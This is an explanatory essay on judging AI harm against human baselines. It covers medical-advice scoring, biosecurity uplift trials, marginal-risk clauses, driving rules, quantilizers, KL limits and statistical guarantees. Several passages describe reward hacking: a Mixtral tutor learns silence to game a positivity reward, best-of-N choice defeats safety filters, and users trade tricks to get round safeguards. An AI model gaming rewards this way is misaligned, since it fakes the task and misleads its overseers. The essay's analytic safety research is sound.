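A diagnosis score gives the same weight to a missed rash and a missed stroke. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tried to count potential harm directly. For 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists, they listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a blood test or prescribing a drug. Three physicians rated whether the benefits of each action outweighed its harms. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed.

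Advice from individual AI systems could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as not recommending an important test. Wu and colleagues also calculated that a doctor who did nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases.

Counting omissions matters a great deal. If only harmful recommendations counted, a chatbot that refused every medical question would get a perfect safety score.

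Doing nothing is also an easy baseline, and every system tested beat it. It is a fair comparison when a patient would otherwise wait months for a specialist, but not when one is available tomorrow.

To compare AI with doctors, Wu and colleagues recruited 101 American generalists. Each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to the language model GPT-5.4, and two with any resources they liked. The outcome was a severity-weighted score combining the share of recommended actions that were appropriate and the share of appropriate actions that were recommended.

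Doctors with access to AI did better than doctors without it, but scored lower than leading models working alone. They often ignored good suggestions, and would have outscored GPT-5.4 if they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans. An AI system could therefore be compared with a doctor without AI, a doctor who uses AI as doctors do now, or a doctor who uses it well, and each is harder to match than the one before.

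The combined score can hide a trade-off. Suppose 90% of one adviser's recommendations are appropriate, but they cover only half of what the patient needs. For another adviser, both figures are 70%. The second gets the higher score, 0.70 against 0.64, but a regulator might reasonably prefer the first because only 10% of its recommendations are inappropriate, compared with 30% for the second.

The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to doctors. The automatic grader often counts an action as missing if the plan only implies it. Busy doctors who write briefly may lose more points this way than language models, which tend to write at length.

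### How much does AI help a beginner?

For dangerous tasks, the usual concern is that AI will help people do something they could not do alone, so the natural comparison is with a similar person without the AI.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. Both groups spent eight weeks on biology tasks chosen for their relevance to biosecurity. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

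So few people in either group succeeded that this result does not rule out a benefit from AI. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates is 0.24 to 2.62. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI had tripled the success rate.

Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all the tasks to get a more sensitive estimate. It suggests that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed.

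The trial tested for any difference between the groups, so it set no margin for an acceptable difference. If a regulator had decided in advance that an AI system must not double a beginner's chance of success, the models would have failed by the standards of a non-inferiority trial, because the data do not rule out a doubling.

The trial also tested models from the summer of 2025. Developers have since released much more capable ones, and many people have had more practice using them, so we can't assume that a finding of no clear effect holds for better models. If the 2025 models had helped beginners a lot, we could expect later ones to help at least as much, unless developers had blocked it. When a trial takes eight weeks to run and months to analyse, developers will nearly always have replaced the models it tested by the time the results are ready.

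It is also getting harder to form a control group that doesn't use AI. Hong and colleagues had to block language models on the control group's computers and network. Nori and colleagues banned search engines from their 2025 test, partly because some show AI-written answers. A control group without AI can still show how much AI has added in total, but it no longer represents what most people could do if one particular model did not exist.

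### What if a rival has already released it?

Marginal risk is the risk an AI system adds to what people could already do without it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that critics of openly released models should show that the models add risk beyond that of existing technology, such as web search. For example, banning a chatbot for repeating information from a library book would not protect anyone, because people could still read the book.

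It is difficult to decide whether "existing technology" includes other AI systems. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) uses a test of whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. On a literal reading, no model would meet that test once another developer had released an equally capable one.

Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with similarly dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

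Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a similar clause in 2025, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

These clauses make sense only if a rival's system that lacks safeguards is equally capable, easy to get and likely to stay available. In that case, a determined attacker will use the rival's system, and strict safeguards elsewhere mostly inconvenience honest users. A model that people have already downloaded will stay available because nobody can recall it, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can soon add safeguards.

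The baseline can also drift upward. Suppose the chance of some disaster is 1% a year without AI, each new AI system adds 0.1 percentage points, and no developer may add more than 0.2 (again, invented figures):

```
Baseline includes earlier AI systems:
    each release adds 0.1               → every release passes
    risk after ten releases             = 2% a year

Baseline stays at 1%:
    after the third release, risk is 0.3 points higher   → fail
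```

This is the same process as biocreep in medicine, except that a weak new drug usually replaces a better one, while a dangerous AI system adds to those already in use.

Drift can occur with only two releases. If two companies release equally dangerous systems in the same week, each can truthfully claim that withdrawing its own would change nothing, because attackers would use the other. Each system therefore has a marginal risk of zero, although withdrawing both would remove the danger.

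OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than its rival does not prevent this, because it sets no minimum. If the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could keep the promise with slightly better ones. The condition about overall risk matters more, but it has the same weakness if OpenAI measures the increase in risk from a level the rival has already raised.

Fixing the baseline at a date would solve the problem. OpenAI does this elsewhere in the same framework, where the threshold for help with biological and chemical weapons compares a novice using AI with a novice using the tools available in 2021. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, instead restricts which sources count. It excludes publicly available information from its definition of catastrophic risk only if a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) provides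 it in a similar form, so developers can't excuse what their model reveals by showing that a rival's model reveals it too.

A fixed baseline may eventually require a developer to guard against things that everyone can do anyway. It also becomes harder to test against as fewer people remember how to work without AI. A regulator could address the first problem by updating the baseline occasionally and publicly, rather than letting it shift with every release.

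### Do any of the thresholds refer to people?

Developers' frameworks mostly treat professional-level performance as a warning sign. One of OpenAI's 2025 thresholds for AI that improves AI is met when a model helps the company's researchers, compared with how they worked in 2024, as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company.

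This reverses the role of the human comparator in driving. A self-driving car that performs as well as a careful driver passes, whereas an AI system that performs as well as a professional researcher needs stronger safeguards. Both rules make sense, because the driving comparison measures how much harm a machine does and the research comparison measures how much it is able to do. A developer's claim of "human-level" performance could therefore count for or against its system, depending on the task.

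The European Union's *Code of Practice for general-purpose AI*, published in July 2025, leaves most of the choice to developers. Companies that sign its safety chapter define their own risk tiers, mainly in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and companies must justify them and explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. They must also include a safety margin to allow for uncertainty.

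The Code contains one comparison with an existing product. A developer may do less testing if its new model is at least as safe as an earlier reference model. One requirement is that the new model score no higher on tests of dangerous capabilities, allowing for negligible error. This resembles a non-inferiority test with almost no margin, so safety can decline only a little over successive comparisons, as long as the tests are good. The comparison is of little use for the most capable new models, because they score higher than all earlier models.

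Neither the Code nor the frameworks described here treat the harm done by a competent human as the limit of acceptable risk. This is understandable for catastrophes, because no profession has an accepted rate of helping people build weapons. It is harder to justify for everyday harms such as bad medical advice, where researchers can count professionals' mistakes. The Code contains little about such harms because it concentrates on large-scale risks.

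American law comes slightly closer to using human conduct as a baseline. California's act covers, among other things, AI systems that provide "expert-level" help with weapons of mass destruction, and systems that act without meaningful human oversight in ways that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did them. The second criterion is a human standard, but a very low one, since anyone who isn't a criminal meets it. Both criteria apply only to catastrophic risks and mainly determine what developers must assess and disclose, not whether they may release a model.

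Congress has yet to pass anything comparable. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The new regulator would presumably be the one to decide how dangerous a model must be to be blocked, and what to compare it with.

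### How good are the human numbers?

Comparisons between AI and people are reliable only if human performance is measured well. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that the usual methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support reliable claims about whether AI outperforms humans.

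Their recommendations resemble clinical trial practice. Researchers should decide which population the baseline represents, recruit enough people from it, and give people and AI systems the same questions under comparable conditions. They should also report the uncertainty in the human scores and disclose who took part and what help they received.

Small samples of experts make for imprecise baselines. Suppose a developer tests five experts, who average 60% with a standard deviation of 15 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average expert runs from about 41% to 79%. If an AI system scores 70%, the developer can't tell whether it is better or worse than the average expert. Adding more questions would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only five people.

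The 2025 version of the Microsoft study shows how even a careful baseline can fall short. Nori and colleagues reported the number of doctors, their experience, how long they took and what they were allowed to use, and gave them the same interface as the AI. But the doctors worked on only 56 of the 304 cases, while the headline AI scores covered all of them. This mismatch did not favour AI, which tended to do better on those 56. The later scores show that the ban on references mattered more.

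*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, calls for developers to disclose the number of people in the human baseline, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them and the conditions they worked under. Under the standard, a developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another reference point. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with this standard. It found that the developers disclosed many of the details inconsistently, and that a few were missing from all three reports.

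Disclosing how the human baseline was chosen is especially important because a developer can benefit from a weak baseline in one test and a strong one in another. A company that sells a medical chatbot benefits from a weak baseline, such as tired generalists with no reference books, because its product then looks better than a doctor. When the same company tests whether its model is dangerously good at biology, comparing it with the best virologists available makes the model look less capable. An outsider who knows only that the model scored above or below "experts" can't tell whether the baseline was chosen fairly.

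## Can "no more harmful than a human" be proved of a machine?

Even a fairly chosen human baseline only shows how a system did on a test, and the system may behave differently elsewhere. A proof would cover every situation in its model, and researchers have developed three main kinds of statement to prove:

```
Careful conduct:    the system never causes a certain harm,
                    as long as others behave as assumed
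Base policy:        expected harm from the system ≤ k × expected harm from people
Statistical test:   the chance of approving a system that is worse
                    than the baseline is at most δ
```

The first makes no comparison with people. The other two can, but with a multiplier or a chance of error attached.

### Rules of careful driving

The best-known example of the first kind is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, a driving-technology company, and presented it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They tried to prove that a self-driving car would never cause a crash, not that it would never be in one, since other drivers can always run into it.

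RSS has five rules. A car must not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must be careful where its view is limited, and it must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. For the first rule, the safe following distance is:

```
d = v·t + ½·a·t² + (v + a·t)²/(2·b) − u²/(2·B)

v, u   speeds of the rear car and the lead car
t      response time of the rear car
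a      the most the rear car accelerates before it responds
b      the least it brakes afterwards
B      the hardest the lead car brakes
```

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 1 second, and the rear car accelerates at up to 2 m/s² before braking at 4 m/s². The lead car brakes at up to 8 m/s².

```
Distance covered before braking:    20 × 1 + ½ × 2 × 1²  = 21 m
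Speed when braking starts:          20 + 2 × 1           = 22 m/s
Distance covered while braking:     22²/(2 × 4)          = 60.5 m
Lead car's stopping distance:       20²/(2 × 8)          = 25 m
Safe distance:                      21 + 60.5 − 25       = 56.5 m
```

The first step of the proof is the calculation above, which covers the worst case. If the lead car brakes as hard as assumed and the rear car responds as late and as weakly as allowed, both stop just before they touch. The second step extends this to a drive of any length. Whenever the gap becomes shorter than the safe distance, the rear car must respond and keep braking until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, and it must not set off again while the gap is unsafe. A drive therefore alternates between periods when the gap is safe and periods when the rear car is responding properly, and no rear-end collision can happen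 in either.

This proof doesn't require crash statistics. After a software change, the developer only has to show that the new software still follows the rules. A computer can also check the mathematics. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a machine-checked proof for following and braking in a lane, which also applies to code generated from the model.

However, the result is only as good as the assumptions, and these can change the safe distance by a factor of almost four:

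| Assumptions | Safe distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| As above | 56.5 m |
| Lead car may brake at 10 m/s² | 61.5 m |
| Lead car may stop instantly | 81.5 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 36.3 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² and responds in 0.5 s | 22.0 m |

The proof is equally valid for every row. But if a car follows at 56.5 metres and the lead car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, the following car could hit it at about 23 km/h. Assuming that the lead car may stop instantly would prevent this, but cars would have to stay so far apart that traffic could not flow normally.

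Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should choose the numbers. An engineering standard, IEEE 2846, lists the assumptions a safety model has to make about other road users, such as how hard the car ahead might brake, but it does not set their values. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS's line between assertive and aggressive driving as social, because it depends on what a particular society accepts. A regulator could use measurements of human driving to set, for instance, the lead car's assumed maximum braking at a level that drivers exceed in only one emergency stop out of 1,000, but it would still have to decide whether that was rare enough.

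The proof also assumes that the car has correctly detected where everyone is. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors separately and statistically. They aim for one death per billion hours of driving, a thousand times fewer than they estimate for human drivers, and rely on independent sensing systems that are unlikely to fail together. Aircraft designers make the same argument about independent components. In both cases, the argument fails if a single cause can disable the systems together, as fog might do to a car's sensors.

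Even with perfect sensors, an RSS car could crash more often than a human driver without causing any of the crashes, like the imagined robotaxis that other drivers keep rear-ending. The fifth rule reduces this problem by requiring evasive action, but mainly once a situation is already dangerous. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* criticises RSS because its simulated driver either does nothing or brakes fully, while a defensive driver eases off early.

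The rule about limited visibility could make the car slow down before a child appears, as a careful driver would near a school. But the engineers would have to assume how fast a hidden child might step or run out. If they assume a walking pace, the car can pass the parked cars much faster than if they assume a sprint.

### Choosing from what people already do

RSS works because a few rules cover most of driving. For broader tasks, a second approach limits how far the machine may depart from a base policy, which is often a pattern of human behaviour. If people rarely do something harmful, the machine will rarely do it either, even if nobody thought to forbid it.

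The simplest version is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. It ranks the actions in the base policy by how useful they seem and picks at random from the top fraction q, so with q = 0.01 it picks from the top 1% (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015).

Taylor proved that a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base policy. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the argument, which takes only a few lines:

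```
D(a) = probability that the base policy takes action a
Q(a) = probability that the quantilizer takes it
c(a) = harm it causes (zero or more)

Actions in the top share q:          Q(a) = D(a)/q
All other actions:                   Q(a) = 0
So for every action:                 Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q
Multiply by c(a) and add them up:    Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)·c(a)
```

(An action that straddles the cut-off gets part of its share, so the limit holds for it too.)

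Suppose people asked to raise a company's profits come up with a million plans, and one of them is a fraud that looks extremely profitable, so their harm rate is one in a million. A system that maximises profit will choose the fraud every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks from the best 10,000 plans, so it chooses the fraud once in 10,000 tries, 100 times as often as people do. If the fraud had looked less profitable than the top 1% of plans, the quantilizer would never have chosen it.

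With q = 0.01, the guarantee is therefore "at most 100 times as harmful as a human". To get "no more harmful", the developer has to set q to 1, and then the machine just imitates people and is no more useful than they are. A developer who wants a harm rate of one in a million with q = 0.01 needs a base policy with a harm rate of one in 100 million, which might mean learning from exceptionally careful people. Taylor also proved that quantilizers offer the best possible guarantee when nothing more is known about the harms, so no other method can avoid this trade-off under that condition.

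The bound also assumes that an action does as much harm when a machine takes it as when a person does. One investor who sells a share in a panic does little damage, but a million copies of the same program selling in the same second could crash the market. Selling would still look harmless when judged by the base policy.

Long tasks are another weakness. Suppose a disaster requires three steps, and people take each one 1 time in 100, so the whole sequence has a chance of one in a million. A quantilizer that chooses afresh from the top 1% of actions at each step can make each step up to 100 times as likely, so the disaster could become certain. If it instead chooses from the top 1% of complete plans, the chance of the whole sequence is at most one in 10,000. But this requires knowing how likely people are to follow each complete plan, and the plans it chooses may be much less useful than a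 sequence of top-1% steps.

Carey tested quantilizers on a pinball game and two other simulated tasks. In all three, the score given to the system was a poor guide to what the designer wanted. The quantilizers did better on every task than systems that only maximised the score, but they clearly beat plain imitation on just one and did somewhat worse on the other two, so it isn't obvious that departing from human behaviour was worth the risk.

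### An imitator that asks for help

A quantilizer requires an estimate of how likely people are to take each action. In practice, a machine has to learn this estimate from examples, and it may be wrong in situations the examples don't cover. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that queries a person when it is uncertain.

The imitator keeps many models of the person it is copying (the demonstrator) and takes seriously those that fit the examples well. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any of these models gives. Suppose two models are left:

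| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Steer | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Ask the demonstrator | – | – | 20% |

The more the models disagree, the more often the imitator asks for help. If even one model gives an action zero probability, the imitator never takes that action on its own.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator asks for help less and less often, and that events that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remain unlikely with the imitator. Their results, unlike earlier ones, don't require the world to restart after a mistake, so they apply even if a single crash would be irreversible. In a toy simulation of a travel agent with fussy clients, the imitator asked for help about 490 times on average over the roughly 12,000 restaurant recommendations it had to make, and no client left in 20 runs.

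The theorem's guarantee is much weaker than this. Suppose there are two possible actions and 1,000 decisions, and the imitator initially gives the correct model a 1% chance and considers any model with at least a thousandth of the combined weight of the models ranked at or above it. The formula then limits the imitator's chance of causing the event to below 100% only if the demonstrator's chance is less than one in a number with hundreds of thousands of zeros. The theorem shows that safe imitation is possible in principle, but it can't be used to certify a real machine.

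It also assumes that one of the imitator's models describes the demonstrator exactly, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is often unrealistic. And the world must respond to the machine as it would to the person. If other drivers take advantage of a robotaxi because they know it will always give way, even perfect imitation of a human driver won't lead to the same events.

### Close to an imitation is not close to a person

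Developers usually train chatbots in a way that resembles the base-policy approach. They first train a model to predict human text, then train it to earn a reward, such as high ratings from users. They add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, typically measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If a system always does something that the original model does with probability p, its divergence is log(1/p). A limit of 10 therefore allows it to always do what the original would do once in about 22,000 conversations.

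*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why limiting a system relative to a learned model of human behavior may not keep it close to people. Suppose no person would ever take a certain action, but the model was trained on too few examples to rule it out and gives it a probability of one in 10,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can make an action up to 100 times as likely as the model does, so it could take this one once in 100 tries. That is within its limit relative to the model, but it exceeds any multiple of the human rate, which is zero.

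More training data helps less than one might expect. An ideal learner considers every possible explanation of its data and favours simple ones. When something happens for the first time, the learner's data fit two hypotheses equally well. One is that people will go on as usual, and the other is that people behave normally until this event and pursue the reward at any cost afterwards. If the second hypothesis takes only 15 more bits to describe, the learner must give it about 1/32,000 of the weight of the first. A system with a KL limit slightly above 10 could then act on the second hypothesis every time. Cohen and colleagues find that the safe limit rises extremely slowly with more data, because however much data the learner has, it will keep meeting new events that are simple to describe.

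They tested part of this argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model. It played a teacher in a written conversation, and its reward depended on how positive a student's replies sounded to an automatic rating system. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a KL limit of 20 for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to write nothing, so the student wrote nothing back. With a limit of 10, it partly succeeded in doing this. Another language model compared the transcripts and rated the original model's teaching better than the silent teacher's 89% of the time.

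Silence used most of the allowance at the start and almost none of it afterwards, because once a conversation contains several empty turns, the original model also gives a high probability to more of them. A limit of 10 should allow only behaviour that occurs at least once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence.

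The experiment used a model that is now old, and it did not test the claim that the best ways of earning reward are simple. The theorem is about an ideal learner that no computer can run. But the basic problem doesn't depend on these details, because a model trained to predict people has to assign some probability to things they might do, and a system seeking reward can exploit any of those possibilities.

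The cautious imitator from 2021 would solve this in theory. It never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, provided that the correct model is among those to which it gives enough weight. A limit set relative to the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit set relative to the demonstrator. However, the system must sometimes pause for human input, and nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator at the scale of a modern language model.

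### Picking the best of many answers

A language model can also work much like a quantilizer without any extra training. It writes N answers to a question, a second model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. If each answer has a one in a million chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of 100 is harmful is at most one in 10,000, the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

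Developers often add a filter that removes answers it considers unsafe. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, prove that choosing the best answer can undo much of the filter's work. Suppose 1% of answers are harmful, get past the filter and score higher than any safe answer, perhaps because they are unusually detailed. The user sees a harmful answer whenever at least one of these turns up:

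```
N = 1:      1 − 0.99      =  1%
N = 100:    1 − 0.99^100  ≈ 63%
N = 500:    1 − 0.99^500  ≈ 99%
```

A better filter only postpones the problem. If it lets through one such answer in 10,000, the chance of at least one harmful result still reaches 95% after about 30,000 answers. A developer could therefore find that the filter's average accuracy is excellent and still have an unsafe system.

Wachi and colleagues also prove a limit that holds for any N, if the system stays close enough to a random choice among the answers that pass the filter. Suppose 1% of those answers are harmful. A quantilizer that picks at random from the better half would give a harmful answer at most 2% of the time. But Wachi and colleagues cap only how much the system concentrates on particular answers overall. Another system with the same overall concentration as the quantilizer could give a harmful answer up to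 11% of the time, because it can concentrate entirely on the harmful ones. A cap on each answer's probability is therefore much safer than a cap on overall concentration. Neither cap removes the harmful answers that the filter let through.

Other recent work is consistent with this. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) links smaller KL penalties to more reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in ways its designer did not want. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes lowering the scores of atypical answers, since the scoring model may be accurate only for typical ones. This is sensible, but it gives up part of the gain, because unusually good answers are also atypical.

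### Approving a new policy only if the data support it

Statistical guarantees are possible without rules of conduct or a perfect imitation. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes an algorithm for replacing an existing policy, such as a rule for choosing which advertisement to show. The user sets a minimum performance and an acceptable chance of error, δ. The algorithm then returns either a new policy or "No Solution Found", and the chance that it returns a policy below the minimum is at most δ.

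The algorithm judges the new policy from records of the old one. Suppose a hospital's current policy gives treatment A to 80% of patients and B to 20%, at random, and the new policy would reverse these shares. Each past patient on B then counts 0.8/0.2 = 4 times, and each patient on A counts 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 times. Here are invented results for 1,000 patients:

```
                       Treatment A        Treatment B
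Patients               800                200
Harmed                 40                 4
Harmed, reweighted     40 × 0.25 = 10     4 × 4 = 16

Old policy:    (40 + 4)/1,000  = 4.4%
New policy:    (10 + 16)/1,000 = 2.6%
```

The new policy looks much safer, but more than half of its estimated harm comes from four patients. If we assume errors in the estimate follow a bell curve, the 95% upper limit is about 3.9%, and the new policy passes. Thomas and colleagues' strictest method doesn't assume this, and a bound of the same type gives an upper limit of about 8%, so the answer would be "No Solution Found". With the same rates, the hospital would need records of roughly 5,000 patients for the policy to pass.

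As in a non-inferiority trial, the new option bears the burden of proof. If the user sets the minimum slightly below the old policy's performance, the difference is the margin. The main contrast is in the evidence:

| | Non-inferiority trial | High-confidence policy improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Patients who receive the new treatment | Records of the old policy, reweighted |
| Key assumption | The standard treatment works as well as it used to | The world still behaves as it did in the records |
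| Blind spot | A poorly run trial can hide a difference | Records contain nothing about actions the old policy never took |

Using old records avoids exposing anyone to an untested policy. But the new policy has to resemble the old one, or the weights become so large that the result depends on a handful of cases. The method also depends on conditions staying the same, and a chatbot's users may change their behaviour in response to it, for example by sharing tricks that get round its safeguards.

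The algorithm must also avoid testing too many candidates on the same data. If it tested 20 bad policies, and each independently had a 5% chance of passing by luck, there would be about a 64% chance that at least one passed. Thomas and colleagues therefore use a fifth of the data to choose one candidate and the rest to test it once.

The same problem arises when a system is updated repeatedly. "High Confidence Policy Improvement" gave the chance of at least one error over many updates as no more than 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this limit to kδ for k updates. With δ at 5%, ten updates could carry a total risk of up to 50%. A developer who wants to keep the total at 5% has to test each of the ten at 0.5%, which takes more data.

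Thomas and others have since generalised the idea into Seldonian algorithms. The user specifies a measurable unwanted behaviour, such as causing dangerously low blood sugar in people with diabetes, and the algorithm returns a solution only if it can show, at a chosen confidence level, that the behaviour stays within a limit. In 2021, Satija, Thomas and others extended this to several goals and safety constraints at once.

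### Letting data set the distance

The newest methods combine a base policy with a statistical test. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) start with a policy known to be safe and a second one optimised for performance. They cap how many times more likely the combined system can be than the safe policy to take any given action. This cap corresponds to 1/q in a quantilizer, but data from the safe policy determine its maximum value.

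This can make the system much more useful. Suppose the safe policy causes harm in 1 case out of 1,000 and the user will accept 1 in 100. Taylor's bound allows for the worst case, in which the system favours exactly the harmful actions, so it permits a cap of only 10. If the data show that the optimised policy avoids most of the harmful actions, the cap could safely be 50 or more.

Prinster and colleagues prove that their method keeps average harm within the chosen limit even with little data. In one experiment on designing biological molecules, a moderate risk limit even improved performance, because the system wasted fewer attempts on molecules that could not work. They also tested a related method on medical questions. It filters the claims in a language model's answer to keep the share of false ones below a limit, and it kept more of the true claims than existing methods did. *Conformal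 Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) uses similar statistical methods to make language-model agents reliable at low cost.

A limit on average harm can hide harm to a small group. To protect patients with one rare disease, the user of a medical chatbot would have to set a separate limit for them and collect enough data about them.

Every statistical guarantee needs a large sample when the harm is rare. By the rule of three, it takes about three million conversations without a harmful one to show that the rate is below one in a million. Reweighting old records usually increases the number needed. A company with a billion users can collect that many conversations in a day, but people or software must then check each one for harm.

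In practice, another model would have to score the chatbot's conversations for harm, and its mistakes would become part of the guarantee. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives examples where an earlier model's harm scores differed greatly from expert judgement because the model reacted to certain words regardless of context. Such a model might rate an answer about how to kill a frozen computer program as harmful, and polite but dangerous advice about medicines as safe. Even if the statistics were flawless and the chatbot stayed within its limit, the limit would apply to the scores and not to what happened to the people who followed its advice.

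## Would a human baseline settle what counts as harm by a general-purpose AI?

Scoring a chatbot's answers for harm requires a definition of harm, and people have never agreed on one. A human baseline seems to avoid this problem. Nurses already give advice over the phone, and society accepts that they sometimes get it wrong. If a chatbot gives the same kind of advice and no more people suffer for it, a regulator could perhaps approve it without defining harm.

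### Why proofs need a baseline

Researchers who want mathematical guarantees for powerful AI would gain the most from a human baseline that settled what counts as harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of methods with three parts. A world model predicts the effects of an AI system's outputs, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification.

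"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks specifications from level 0 (no specification) to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. Engineers already work at level 3, writing formal rules for limited properties such as a robot's distance from obstacles. Nobody has anything close to level 7. Even "never give harmful advice" is too hard to specify formally, because whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases.

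Dalrymple and colleagues think society should decide how much risk is acceptable, ideally through collective deliberation. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, would also keep humans in charge of the specification, with AI helping them to make it complete. They admit that "don't drive humanity extinct" is hard to formalise and suggest starting with easier properties, such as nobody being able to get into a computer without valid credentials. They compare their proposed standards with those a drug company must meet at the FDA. But the FDA compares a new drug with a placebo or an existing drug, using a margin that people choose, and has no formula for harm.

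Dalrymple and colleagues do offer a formal definition of harm as a starting point. Each outcome has a utility from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and an event causes harm if it meets two conditions:

```
Below the default:   utility of the actual outcome < default utility
Avoidable:           an alternative would have led to a better outcome
```

Suppose someone with chest pain asks a chatbot what to do, and it recommends rest. The person's outcome is 0.6, but it would have been 0.9 if they had gone to hospital. The advice was harmful if the default is 0.8, perhaps because that is the usual outcome for people who call a nurse, but harmless if the default is 0.5, the usual outcome without advice. The definition doesn't set the default, so anyone using it has to choose a baseline first.

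Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work of this kind through its Safeguarded AI programme, which has changed a good deal since 2024. One of the programme's original aims was to build consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. Ammann, the programme's director, writes in her revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international consensus has become less likely. ARIA has also moved £18 million from training AI models to tools for writing and checking proofs. ARIA (2025) explained that it expected many of the AI capabilities it needed to arrive soon anyway.

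ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme runs until the end of 2027 and is focusing on cybersecurity first. The programme's page announces £22 million for eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

One example specification in Ammann's plan caps the probability of a harmful outcome "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual". Doing nothing is also a baseline, and its strictness varies greatly by task. A power grid soon fails if nobody controls it, so even a poor controller could beat doing nothing. The plan leaves open who can legitimately decide what risk is acceptable and calls for research on how to combine the views of the people affected.

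### Has the problem only moved?

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that proofs only move the hard part of safety, because someone must still show that the world model matches the world. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, also writes mostly about modelling, but adds that a proof of safety requires a full specification of harm. He doubts that this is possible for misinformation, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

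In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) applies the objection to values. He argues that written principles "shift the alignment problem to the specification itself". Some philosophers would accept whatever principles a fair process produces, but he replies that people would then have to agree on what makes a process fair.

This objection also applies to a baseline, because someone has to choose its six elements. Counting only deaths leaves out a patient who spends a week in avoidable pain. Choosing a nurse rather than no advice as the comparator implies a view about how much help people should be able to expect.

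But a general theory of harm would require much larger choices than these, such as how to weigh a death against a loss of privacy or a rigged election. For a baseline for phone advice, people with very different values can agree that missing a heart attack is bad, and then bargain over how often it may happen.

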